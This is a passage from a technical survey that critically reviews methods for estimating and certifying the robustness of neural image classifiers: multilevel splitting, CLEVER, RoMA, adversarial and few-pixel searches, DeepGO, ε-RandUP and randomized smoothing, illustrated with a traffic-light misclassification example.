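In *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023) use the network's gradient to guide the walk towards lower margins. Their walk needs a smooth distribution, so they replace the hard thresholds with a weighting that favours low margins more strongly at each stage. They prove that the estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over repeated runs, and that it converges to the true value as the number of images grows. They do not prove a confidence level for a single run.

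### How splitting goes wrong

An unbiased estimator can still be wrong in nearly every run. Suppose the true failure probability is q, and a method returns zero in 99 runs out of 100 and 100q in the other. Its average is exactly q, but most analysts who use it will conclude that the network never fails. Tit and colleagues note that estimates of rare events tend to be too low, with occasional large overestimates making up the average. In a safety assessment, underestimates are the worse error because they make the network look safer than it is.

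One cause is poor mixing, where the walk is too short or too slow to spread the copies over the whole region below the threshold. The 10,000 images then lie only near a few survivors. On a digit classifier with a violation probability of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, Tit and colleagues found that Webb and colleagues' method greatly underestimated this probability with short walks and came close only with 500 steps or more. The gradient-guided version needed about ten steps. On ResNet18, for a photograph with a violation probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, Webb and colleagues' method returned zero even with long walks and many images.

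The digit figure comes from a long run of Tit and colleagues' own method, so it is not an independent reference value. The ResNet18 figure is large enough to check by plain sampling, since a billion draws would estimate it to within about 30%.

When the walk mixes poorly, usually the estimate keeps rising as the walk gets longer, repeated runs differ by more than the theory predicts, or the failing images at the end are nearly identical. An analyst can keep doubling the length of the walk until the estimate stops changing, and can also increase the noise until failures are common enough to compare the estimate with one from plain sampling.

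A run may miss an isolated failure region without any sign that it exists. Suppose the noisy versions of the red light include a broad valley, where the margin falls to 0.3 but no further, and a separate pit that holds a millionth of the probability. Half of the images in the pit fail, so q is 5 × 10⁻⁷. There is a 99% chance that the first 10,000 draws all miss the pit. Once the threshold is lower than the margins between the valley and the pit, the walk cannot cross from one to the other, because it rejects every image whose margin is above the threshold. All the copies settle in the valley, the thresholds approach 0.3, and the run returns zero. Repeated runs also return zero 99 times out of 100, although ten million plain samples would almost certainly include a failure.

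Splitting could be particularly unreliable for few-pixel changes, because it works only if images with low margins tend to be near images that fail. If one colour at one pixel makes the network classify the light as green and every other one-pixel change leaves the margin near 2.8, ranking images by margin doesn't help find the failure.

Another approach is to find the failure regions first. Importance sampling draws more often from a chosen region and gives each failure there a smaller weight. A failing image that is 1,000 times as likely under the new sampling scheme as under the input distribution counts as one thousandth of a failure. In *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, Tit and Furon (2024) choose the region with an adversarial attack. They acknowledge that the result depends on how good the attack is, and that the method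 can't handle inputs as large as ImageNet photographs. Bai, Huang and colleagues locate the important failure points with mixed integer programming, an exact optimisation method. This guards better against missing a separate region, but presumably has the same limits on network size as formal verification.

### CLEVER and the steepest slope

A fitted curve can give an estimate even when no sample comes near a failure. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLEVER, which uses such a curve to estimate the smallest input change that could alter a network's answer. This estimate is a distance rather than a probability, but it depends on extrapolating from samples in the same way.

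CLEVER starts from a sound theorem. Suppose the red score exceeds the green score by 2.8, and a change of size 1 can reduce this lead by at most 4 anywhere near the photograph. Then no change smaller than 2.8/4 = 0.7 can turn the answer green. In general, if g is the lead over another class and L is the largest gradient norm of g within a distance R of the photograph x₀, the lead stays positive for every change δ with

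$$\|\delta\| < \min\big\{g(x_0)/L,\; R\big\}.$$

The analyst takes the smallest such distance over all the other classes. L is a local Lipschitz constant. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible for a large network, so CLEVER estimates it.

*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes a software library that includes CLEVER and sets out CLEVER's procedure. CLEVER draws batches of random images within distance R, calculates the gradient norm at each image, and keeps the largest norm from each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. Extreme-value theory predicts that, under certain conditions, the maximum of a very large batch follows one of three families of distributions, of which only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper endpoint. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that CLEVER estimates this endpoint and uses it as the largest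 gradient norm.

The prediction applies to very large batches, and real batches may be too small. If the network is steep only in a region of probability 10⁻⁶, most batches will miss that region, and the fitted end-point will reflect the gentler slopes elsewhere. ReLU networks are difficult because they are piecewise linear. The gradient is constant on each piece, so its norm takes only finitely many values, and the steepest piece can be tiny.

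Weng and colleagues reported that CLEVER scores were consistent with the sizes of successful attacks on networks including ResNet, Inception-v3 and MobileNet. This is some evidence that the score is useful for ordinary networks. But a successful attack shows only that the smallest harmful change is no larger than the attack, so CLEVER's estimates of that change could still be too high.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and constructed a case where the estimate fails. In this case, a layer in front of a fragile network rounds each pixel value to one of 255 levels. This hardly changes the image, so the network remains fragile. But the rounding function is flat except at its jumps, and a random sample almost never lands exactly on one. Every sampled gradient is therefore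 zero, and CLEVER rates the network as highly robust.

The theorem applies only to Lipschitz functions, and a staircase function isn't Lipschitz, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a short, steep ramp. This makes the function Lipschitz, and samples are less likely to land on narrower ramps. Computer rounding can produce similar flat areas by accident, and CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

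Researchers call this problem gradient masking, and it was common at the time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of the defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on it.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), a reply from CLEVER's developers, points out that CLEVER uses a network's raw scores, so it avoids the flat areas that appear when a final layer squashes scores into probabilities. CLEVER also samples gradients at many random points, so some are likely to fall outside a small masked area around the photograph. The paper treats non-differentiable layers, such as rounding, as a separate case.

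These are good answers to accidental masking and to a staircase that the analyst knows about. Goodfellow had already accepted that an informed user could remove the staircase. The reply about masking in general does not cover narrow ramps that nearly every sample misses, so the objection still holds against using CLEVER as a guarantee. It is less clear how often the problem occurs. Webb and colleagues cite Goodfellow for the claim that CLEVER's estimate is often larger than a change already known to fool the network, but Goodfellow's paper uses constructed examples and does not measure how often this happens.

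### RoMA: reading a rate from a normal curve

RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment; Levy and Katz, 2021) extrapolates the violation probability from a sample. It draws random perturbations of an image, typically 1,000, and records the highest confidence that the network assigns to any wrong class for each one. It then tests whether these values follow a normal distribution, using the Anderson-Darling test, which gives extra weight to the tails. If the values pass, RoMA calculates the probability that a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would produce a value above a chosen threshold.

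If the values do not pass, RoMA applies a Box-Cox transformation and tests again. This transformation replaces each value x with (x^λ − 1)/λ, or with ln x if λ is zero, and software picks the λ that makes the data look most normal. If the transformed values fail too, RoMA reports no result.

In one of Levy and Katz's examples, the wrong-class confidence has a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. With a threshold of 0.6, about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, RoMA gives the image a robustness score of 95.91%. This score depends heavily on the threshold. On these figures, the network misclassifies about half of the perturbed images, because confidences add up to one and a wrong class with more than 0.5 must have beaten the correct class. RoMA leaves out most of these errors because it counts only those made with at least 60% confidence. The reasoning is that a safety-critical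 system would warn its operator when confidence is low.

The network in this example was a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10. Fewer than 13% of the 10,000 test images gave normally distributed values without a transformation. With Box-Cox, RoMA returned a result for about 90% of the images in one experiment and 82% of the queries in another. Levy and Katz suggest that an analyst can sometimes resolve a failure by taking more samples or testing other images. But more samples usually make a normality test harder to pass, because they reveal smaller departures from normality, and replacing the images that failed could bias the overall result.

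Average failure rates in the 90% experiment ranged from 0.61% for trucks to 2.89% for cats. Estimating rates this high does not require a fitted curve. The experiment already had about a million perturbed images per class, and counting the failures among them would have given precise averages without assuming a distribution.

### What exact counting confirmed

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) mainly applies RoMA to language models, but it also compares RoMA with Exact Count, an algorithm that divides the input space until it can calculate the exact share of violations. The comparison used small synthetic networks and five ACAS Xu networks.

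| Network | Exact violation rate | RoMA's violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic 2_20 | 20.88% | 20.76% |
| Synthetic 2_56 | 55.44% | 54.44% |
| Synthetic 2_68 | 68.20% | 67.94% |
| Synthetic 5_09 | 10.60% | 9.64% |
| Synthetic 5_50 | 50.33% | 50.48% |
| Synthetic 5_95 | 95.35% | 95.41% |
| Five ACAS Xu networks | No result in 24 hours | 0.82% to 2.79% |

RoMA and Exact Count agreed to within one percentage point wherever both finished. But Exact Count finished on none of the ACAS Xu networks, so it can't be used to check RoMA's estimates there. On the synthetic networks, the lowest violation rate was 10.6%, which a few hundred plain samples would detect. An error of one percentage point is acceptable at that rate, but an estimate with the same error would be useless for a rate of one in a million.

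Plain sampling gives a better check for ACAS Xu. RoMA's 0.82% is reasonably close to the 0.75% that Marzari and colleagues found by plain sampling for what appears to be the same case on network 2.1. But RoMA took almost 13 minutes and plain sampling took less than a second, though on different hardware.

### gRoMA: averaging over images

RoMA's score applies to one image. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) averages the scores of 100 images from a class to estimate the robustness of the whole class. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the averages ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes.

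The paper used Hoeffding's inequality to limit the chance that an average is off by more than five percentage points. This margin is more than ten times the gap between the best and worst classes, which makes it too wide to rank them. It is also more than fifty times the estimated failure rate for airplanes.

The probabilities for the margin are doubtful as well. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz report that, in every class, the chance of exceeding it is less than 0.16%. Hoeffding's inequality requires a range that is certain to contain every score, but they used five standard deviations on either side of the mean, estimated from the scores. The only certain range is from 0 to 1. With that range and 100 images, the inequality only guarantees that the chance of overstating robustness by five points is at most 61%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 922 images.

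Hoeffding's inequality accounts only for random error in sampling the images, not for errors in the normal curve for each image or for images that do not represent the class. For airplanes, Levy and colleagues focused on pictures of one airliner, the Airbus A320-200, and expected a high score for that reason. They acknowledge that the method depends on representative samples.

### A good fit does not establish the far tail

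The Anderson-Darling test does not guarantee that RoMA's scores are sound. Levy and Katz claim that it does, because it stops the algorithm from treating an abnormal distribution as normal, but passing the test means only that it detected no departure from normality. We already know there is a departure here, since confidence cannot exceed 1 and a normal distribution has no upper limit. The normal approximation may still be excellent for common values, but how far into the tail it remains good is an open question.

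Suppose the highest wrong-class confidence for a red light looks normally distributed, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 is six standard deviations above the mean, and a normal variable exceeds it about once in a billion draws. Levy and Katz cite the same number, per operating hour, as the aviation target for extremely improbable failures. Now suppose one noisy image in 10,000 falls into a small region where the network gives green a confidence of 0.9.

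A thousand samples have a 90% chance of missing this region. When they do, the recorded values are a sample from a normal distribution and pass the test as often as any normal sample would. RoMA then reports a failure rate of about one in a billion, while the true rate is 100,000 times higher. A more sensitive test would not help, because none of the recorded values came from the region.

If a thousand samples contain no failures, counting alone rules out failure rates of about 0.46% or more at 99% confidence. Any lower figure from the same samples depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Assuming a shape can be reasonable when physics or long experience supports it, as it may for some kinds of sensor noise. But the curve here describes the network's response to noise, and a network can respond quite differently in a small region that the samples missed.

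An analyst can at least test the curve beyond the data used to fit it. For example, the analyst can fit it to 1,000 samples, use it to predict the confidence level that one image in 10,000 should exceed, and then draw ten million fresh samples. About 1,000 of them should exceed that level. If 5,000 do, the curve underestimates the probability of exceeding it by a factor of five. If the counts match there and at higher levels, the results support the curve down to probabilities of roughly one in a million, but estimating a probability of one in a billion still requires extrapolating by another factor of a thousand.

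## Search directly for the worst input

A directed search can find failures on almost every image even when thousands of random changes find none. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, used gradients to look for small changes that made the photograph classifier VGG19 change its answer, and found one for 97% of photographs. They then made 2,000 random changes to each of these photographs, up to ten times as long as the change the search had found. For 98.6% of the photographs, none of the 2,000 altered the answer. (The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.)

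### Why random changes miss

Suppose the margin is a linear function of the colour values, so the decision boundary, where the margin is zero, is flat. The shortest change that reaches the boundary is perpendicular to it and has length r. Any change at right angles to this shortest change runs parallel to the boundary and does not affect the margin.

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528 colour values, so a random change of length r is spread over 150,528 directions, only one of which points at the boundary. Because the squared length is the sum of the squares of the parts, the part in that direction has a standard deviation of r/√d, or r/388. To reach the boundary, that part would have to equal r, which is 388 standard deviations.

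If the noise is t times as long as the shortest adversarial change, the boundary is 388/t standard deviations away, and the chance of crossing it is about

$$P(\text{crossing}) \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{d}}{t}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Such a variable exceeds 4.75 about once in a million draws, so the noise must be 388/4.75, or about 82, times as long as the adversarial change to cross that often.

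| Length of the noise, as a multiple of r | Standard deviations to the boundary | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38.8 | about 10⁻³²⁹ |
| 82 | 4.75 | 1 in a million |
| 167 | 2.33 | 1 in 100 |
| 388 | 1 | 16 in 100 |

If colour values run from 0 to 1 and r is 1, an adversarial change that affects all values equally alters each by about two thirds of a brightness level out of 255, which nobody would see. Random noise 82 times as long alters each value by about 54 levels and covers the photograph in heavy grain. The adversarial change can be much smaller because its effects add up, while those of random noise mostly cancel.

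### How far deep networks follow the linear case

The boundaries of a deep network are curved. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the factor of √d still holds approximately if the curvature is small enough. They also showed that an attacker who can search only within m randomly chosen directions needs a change about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one. If m is a hundredth of d, the change needs to be only about ten times as long.

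Their measurements support the theorem for such partly random changes. On VGG-19, over 1,000 images, the formula was accurate to within 4% on average, down to m = d/100. This tests the formula only up to a factor of ten, well short of the factor of 388 for a single random direction. For a single random direction, the theorem requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be at least 750,000 times the distance to the boundary, but the curvature that Fawzi and colleagues estimated from plots supports the theorem only down to about m = d/1,000. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the analysis to other noise, including sparse noise, and reported that its bounds accurately predicted the robustness of deep image classifiers.

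Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested the linear case with Gaussian noise. If noise with standard deviation σ in each colour value causes errors at a rate μ, a flat boundary must be −σΦ⁻¹(μ) away, which is 2.33σ for an error rate of 1%. For most images and networks they tried, an attack found an error at roughly this distance. Adversarial training produced exceptions. On CIFAR-10 it moved the boundary further away than the formula predicts, and on handwritten digits it improved resistance to small attacks but not to noise.

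The formula can also overestimate the distance to the nearest error when it uses the error rate for only one wrong class. In one example, with noise of typical length about 31, the network classified a panda as a miniature poodle in 0.1% of draws. The formula put the nearest input classified as a miniature poodle at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could target any wrong class found an input classified as an indri, a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

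Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that holds for boundaries of any shape. If Gaussian noise causes errors at a rate μ below one half, at least half of the noisy images are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For an error rate of one in a million, this distance is 4.75σ, while a noisy photograph is typically 388σ from the original. So even at this low error rate, at least half of the noisy photographs are about 82 times closer to an error than to the original.

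Other measurements fit the linear case less well. On traffic signs of 30 by 30 pixels, Sutton and colleagues found that 2,000 random changes up to ten times as long as the adversarial one caused an error on 36% of the vulnerable test images. A flat boundary would give about 0.02%. The gap is probably partly because their attack measured the distance along a single direction per image, so the true shortest change may have been much shorter.

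Curvature may be another reason. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the shortest change that altered a network's answer on a small photograph, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for 50 directions. The decision boundary, where the network's answer changes, was close to the photograph in all 50 directions and usually in random mixtures of them. With ten classes, flat boundaries would allow at most nine such directions, so the boundaries must bend around the photograph, unless the search often missed the shortest change. A search therefore has many ways to reach a counterexample. Random noise still rarely reaches one, because 50 directions are a small fraction of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

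Higher resolution makes attacks easier, as the linear case predicts. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), the average squared change per value needed for an attack fell by a factor of 15 as images grew from 64 to 400 pixels a side. This figure would have fallen by a factor of 39 if the distance to the boundary had stayed the same. The paper leaves open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real images or the networks themselves.

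### Feature-guided search as a game

The search that Wicker and colleagues used on traffic lights needs only the network's outputs, not its gradients. It starts with SIFT (Scale-Invariant Feature Transform), an older computer-vision algorithm that finds spots lighter or darker than their surroundings and records each one's position, size and strength. The search then centres a bell-shaped distribution on each spot and gives stronger spots more weight, so it picks pixels in prominent features more often.

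The search then becomes a two-player game. One player picks a feature, and the other picks a pixel in it and chooses whether to raise or lower its colour values. They continue until the network gives the wrong answer or the image leaves the perturbation set. The reward for a wrong answer is one divided by the size of the change, so a failure after three altered colour values earns 1/3 and a failure after twelve earns 1/12. The second player can help the first, oppose it or move at random, but in the experiments it always helped, so the two acted as one searcher.

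The full game has far too many positions to explore, roughly 50,000¹⁰⁰ for a large photograph. Monte Carlo tree search, a method also common in programs that play board games, explores only part of it. Each round follows moves that it has tried before, adds a new one, plays random moves to the end, and credits the reward to every move along the way. At each position, it picks the move j with the highest value of

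$$\bar r_j + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_j}},$$

where r̄ⱼ is the move's average reward, nⱼ is how often the search has tried it, and n is the number of visits to the position. After 20 visits, a move with 15 tries and an average reward of 0.33 scores 0.96, while a move with four tries and an average of 0.30 scores 1.52. The search picks the less explored move, even though its average is lower.

### One pixel in the Nexar network

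Wicker and colleagues ran this search on 1,000 dashboard-camera images from the Nexar challenge. It took about 0.3 seconds per image and needed to change 4.85 of the 37,632 colour values on average. Besides the image classified as green with 90% confidence, there were three images of red lights that the network classified as green after one pixel was changed, with 68%, 95% and 78% confidence.

They then took all 500 images that the network did not already classify as green, including images with no traffic light, and tried to make the network classify them as green. The search succeeded on every image, changing an average of 3.23 colour values. Since one pixel has three colour values, changing a single pixel was probably enough for most images.

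It also seems to have been easier to make the network call a red light green than to make it call a green light red. Causing any wrong answer can't take more changes than causing the answer green specifically. So if the search found nearly the smallest changes, the other 500 images, which the network already called green, must have needed about 6.5 values changed on average for the overall average to be 4.85.

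The network was weak. Its test accuracy peaked at about 87%, so it misclassified roughly one in eight unaltered images. Wicker and colleagues call it the winner of the challenge, but Nexar lists this model, by Alon Burg, in third place. The contest rewarded small models, and this one had three convolutional layers and took up 1.2 megabytes. The result therefore doesn't show how image classifiers typically behave. In four examples on VGG16, the same search needed 113 to 287 pixel changes.

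The search also caused an error in YOLO, a widely used object detector. Kwiatkowska reports in *Are we safe in self-driving cars?* that 11 white pixels made YOLO label a photograph of an Oxford traffic light as an oven. The researchers then printed the altered image and photographed it from several angles and distances, and YOLO still got it wrong. But they call the example "somewhat artificial", because a car's controller would also use other sensors.

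Changing one particular pixel is also hard from outside the camera, because a mark on a real traffic light covers different pixels as the car approaches. Physical attacks use larger changes, such as the printed patches in *Fool the Stoplight*. These patches also caused red-to-green errors, including in "universal" tests, where one patch has to work on many images.

### What a complete search would guarantee

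A search of the whole game would find the smallest counterexample on a grid of images whose colour values differ from the original by multiples of a fixed step τ. If τ is one brightness level, the grid contains every image the camera can record, so a complete search is as conclusive and as slow as enumeration.

The experiments allowed far fewer options for each changed pixel, which could become only pure white or pure black. A Nexar image therefore has only 25,088 one-pixel variants, which a computer evaluating 10,000 images a second could check in 2.5 seconds. Checking all the three-pixel variants would take about eight years, so guided search becomes useful when more pixels may change.

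Wicker and colleagues also give a condition under which a grid with no failures rules out failures between its points. The network must have a Lipschitz constant ħ, and the step must satisfy

$$\tau \le \frac{2\ell}{\hbar},$$

where ℓ is the smallest difference in confidence between two images that the network puts in different classes. But if a network's scores vary continuously, two almost identical images can lie on either side of a boundary, so the difference can be as small as we like and no positive step qualifies. Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating ℓ from training and test images, but these will rarely include such close pairs, so the estimate would be too high.

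Another gap in the proof is its assumption that every image is within τ/2 of a grid image, where distance is the sum of the absolute changes. This is true if only one colour value can change. If two can change, the centre of a grid square is τ/2 from the nearest grid images in each value, or τ in total. For n values, the grid has to be n times finer to keep every image within τ/2. A sound version would compare the margin at each grid image with the most it could fall within the surrounding cell.

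In practice, the search stops at a time limit or after a set number of rounds, such as 10 or 20, without finding a smaller change. Neither rule guarantees that it has found the smallest change. With a minute per image, the search changed 14.1 pixels on average to fool a digit classifier, while the published average for a gradient-based attack was 8.5.

### Gradient searches and few-pixel searches

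A gradient shows how the margin changes with each colour value, and computing it takes only about as much computation as a few runs of the network. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, starts from a random image in the perturbation set and takes a step that lowers the margin. If the step leaves the set, PGD moves to the nearest image inside it. It repeats this many times and then restarts from other random images. Multilevel splitting also moves images towards lower margins, but unlike an attack, it must account for the input distribution because it estimates a probability.

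Gradient masking can defeat a gradient-based attack, and testing with random noise is a useful way to detect the masking. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that only hid the gradients and found that none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. A defence that moved the decision boundary farther from the inputs would usually improve this accuracy.

Gradients are less helpful when only a few inputs may change, because they describe the effect of small changes, while a few-pixel attack changes a few values a lot. Choosing which pixels to change is also harder because there are many possible positions, a problem that also slows few-pixel verifiers. One alternative is differential evolution, which starts with a set of candidate changes, creates new ones by adding the difference between two candidates to a third, and keeps those that make the network's output worse.

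*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) applied differential evolution to networks that stand in for simulations of heat and flow in nuclear reactors. With three changed inputs and a 30% error threshold, differential evolution succeeded on one network in 94.5% of cases and random changes in 1.0%. On another network, with ten changed inputs, the figures were 62.3% and 1.6%. Random changes had only 50 tries per case, so a difference in the number of tries may explain some of the gap.

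### What a counterexample settles

Let S be the perturbation set and x̂ the image with the lowest margin that a search has found. Whatever the method, the worst-case margin satisfies

$$\min_{x \in S} m(x) \le m(\hat{x}).$$

If x̂ has a margin of −0.9, at least one image in the set fails, and the worst-case margin is −0.9 or lower. Similarly, the highest output a search finds is a lower bound on the true maximum.

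If the lowest margin found is 0.3, the inequality holds at every input tried, but the true minimum could be 0.29 or −5. Only a proof can give a lower bound on it. If a verifier proves that the margin never falls below −1.5, the minimum is between −1.5 and 0.3, and a counterexample may still exist. If the proven lower bound is 0.1, no counterexample exists, and the lowest margin found is within 0.2 of the minimum.

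Even a thorough search can miss a counterexample. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting attacks elsewhere. They kept the 206 planted counterexamples that were found neither by PGD, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, nor by AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. The inputs had between 10 and 75 values, far fewer than a photograph has.

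On one network with 25 inputs, where each value could change by up to 0.5, the counterexamples were on average 0.00026 from an input that the network classified correctly. If the failing region extends about that far in every direction, it fills roughly 10⁻⁸² of the perturbation set, so random sampling would not find it either. These networks show that strong attacks can miss failures, but not how often this happens in networks that were not designed to hide them.

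The planted counterexamples also exposed errors in two verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, which reported proofs of some properties that Zhou and colleagues knew to be false. A mistake in a software library that both tools used caused the errors, and the library's developers then corrected it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a version of the benchmark in which every property has a counterexample, so any reported proof probably means that the verifier has a bug.

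## Use structure to turn samples into a worst-case bound

Sampled outputs bound the worst case only if the analyst also knows how the function behaves between samples, and a bound on its slope is enough. If no useful slope bound is available for the network itself, the analyst can build a voting classifier around it whose answers provably change slowly as the input changes. The analyst can also leave the network as it is and prove a bound on its violation probability instead of its worst case.

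### Covering the input space

Suppose the output f has Lipschitz constant L on the perturbation set S, and every input in S is within a distance r of one of the samples x₁, …, xₙ. The output at any input is then at most Lr higher than the output at the nearest sample, so

$$\max_{x \in S} f(x) \;\le\; \max_i f(x_i) + Lr.$$

This rules out the tall, narrow spikes that tolerance limits cannot exclude. If f is zero everywhere except on an interval of width one millionth, and L is 10, the spike can be at most 0.000005 high.

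The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose each input lies between 0 and 1, r is 0.05, and distance is the largest change to any one input. A grid then needs 10 samples for one input, 100,000 for five, and 100 million for eight. For the 784 pixels of a digit image, it needs 10⁷⁸⁴. Random samples leave gaps, so covering the space takes even more of them. For five inputs, one way to cover the space is to divide it into 3.2 million small cubes and require a sample in each, which takes about 63 million random draws for 99% confidence.

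For a photograph, extra samples don't improve the bound. Suppose each of its 150,528 colour values may shift by up to 0.03. The original photograph is within 11.6 of every image in the set (in straight-line distance), so running the network once on it covers the set with r = 11.6. If we draw a million random images, the nearest one to any given corner of the set is typically 13.3 away, which is further than the original. With a margin of 2.8, the bound therefore proves stability only if L is below 0.24.

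### DeepGO and the sawtooth

Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, chose the samples one at a time, which takes far fewer samples than a grid. Their tool, DeepGO, searches for the lowest and highest values an output can take when a few inputs vary.

Suppose one input varies from 0 to 1, the margin is 2.8 at 0 and 2.0 at 1, and L is 4. The margin can't drop below the line through the left endpoint with slope −4 or the line through the right endpoint with slope 4. These lines meet at 0.6, at a height of 0.4, so the margin is at least 0.4 everywhere. DeepGO then runs the network at 0.6. If the margin there is 1.9, the single tooth splits into two, each with its lowest point at 1.15, so the minimum is between 1.15 and 1.9. DeepGO keeps evaluating the network at the lowest point of the sawtooth until these two limits are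 close enough.

With several inputs, the searches are nested, so each trial value of the first input requires a search over the second, and so on. If each search took ten trials, eight inputs would take 100 million runs, though DeepGO has an adaptive scheme that reduces this. The number of runs depends on how many inputs vary, and the size of the network affects only the time per run. On networks with two inputs and up to 1,000 neurons, DeepGO took about five seconds on average, 36 times faster than SHERLOCK, a verifier of the time. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) identifies the number of varying inputs as the method's main restriction. It also describes DeepTRE, a related tool that computes converging bounds for changes to a few pixels.

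Ruan and colleagues let eight chosen pixels of a small digit image take any value. For one image of a zero, the network's confidence in "zero" started at 99.95% and stayed between 74.36% and 99.98%, so they concluded that no change to those pixels could change the classification. That conclusion depends on the error tolerance, which was 0.05. Errors add up across nested searches, so if each of the eight searches had an error of 0.05, the true minimum could be as low as 34%. For another network and an image of a nine, confidence in "nine" fell to 1.8% and the network classified the image as an eight. Because this result is a counterexample, it holds for any value of L.

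The proof also requires a valid L. Ruan and colleagues show that the common layer types all have Lipschitz constants. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid constant for the network, but it is often much too large. For the two-neuron network that outputs the absolute value of x, the product is 2, while the true constant is 1. If each of ten layers doubled the estimate, it would be about 1,000 times too large.

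A smaller L makes the search faster, so DeepGO can also estimate L as the steepest slope observed so far times a factor above 1. Ruan and colleagues argue that this estimate eventually exceeds the true constant, but the search may stop before it does. If the first two runs return the same value, the formula gives a slope of zero, the two limits coincide, and the search ends immediately. A range based on an estimated L is therefore not proven, and it has the same weakness as CLEVER.

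*Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) presents a successor called DeepAgn that needs only the network's outputs. It also handles recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time. DeepAgn cannot calculate L without the weights, so it estimates L from observed slopes. Zhang and colleagues call its guarantees provable, but they hold only if the estimate is at least as large as the true L when the search stops.

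### ε-RandUP: random samples and a safety margin

Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, worked out how many random samples are enough when L is known. Their algorithm, ε-RandUP, runs the network on M random inputs, takes the convex hull of the outputs, and extends it by ε in every direction. The extended hull contains every possible output with probability at least

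$$1 - D\,(1-\Lambda)^M.$$

Here D is the number of balls of radius ε/(2L) needed to cover the boundary of the input set, and Λ is the smallest probability, over all boundary points, that a random sample lands within that radius of the point. All M samples miss a given ball with probability at most (1 − Λ)^M, so the probability that they miss at least one of the D balls is at most D(1 − Λ)^M. If every ball contains a sample, every boundary input is within ε/L of a sample, so its output is within ε of a sampled output.

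This proof covers only the boundary of the input set, so it must assume that the most extreme outputs come from boundary inputs. The absolute-value network breaks this assumption. Its inputs run from −1 to 1 and both ends give an output of 1, but its lowest output, 0, comes from the middle. An analyst who sampled only the two ends would report that every output is within ε of 1. If the assumption is in doubt, the samples have to cover the whole input set.

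Lew and colleagues applied ε-RandUP to a controller with two inputs and two layers of five neurons. When L = 1 and ε = 0.02, 1,400 samples from the boundary give 99.99% confidence. If L were 10, the balls would be a tenth as wide, and the same guarantee would take roughly 16,000 samples. The number of balls also grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so ε-RandUP, like a grid, is impractical for photographs.

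### Randomized smoothing: a classifier with a known slope

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) avoids the search for L by changing the classifier. The smoothed classifier g makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value in each copy, runs the original network f on the noisy copies, and returns the class that f chooses most often.

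Let p be the probability that f chooses the winning class on a noisy copy, and suppose p is above one half. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer for every image within a distance

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

of the original, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For p = 0.99, R is 2.33σ.

The proof asks how badly f could behave, given only p. Suppose an attacker moves the image by δ, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. We want the f that keeps the winning class on a share p of the old cloud but on as little as possible of the new one. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about choosing the best test between two distributions, identifies this worst case. In the form that *UniCR* (2022) gives, f should assign the winning class to the points where the new cloud is least dense relative to the old one. For two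 Gaussian clouds of the same shape, these points are all on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. That boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image, so moving by δ reduces the winning share to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than R.

Ford and colleagues used the same distance to predict where a network's nearest error should be, but they assumed a flat boundary. Here f can have a boundary of any shape, because a flat one is the worst case. Cohen and colleagues also cite a later result that restates the theorem as a slope limit, in which Φ⁻¹ of the winning share has Lipschitz constant 1/σ. The analyst knows this constant without looking at the weights, and it is the same for any number of pixels.

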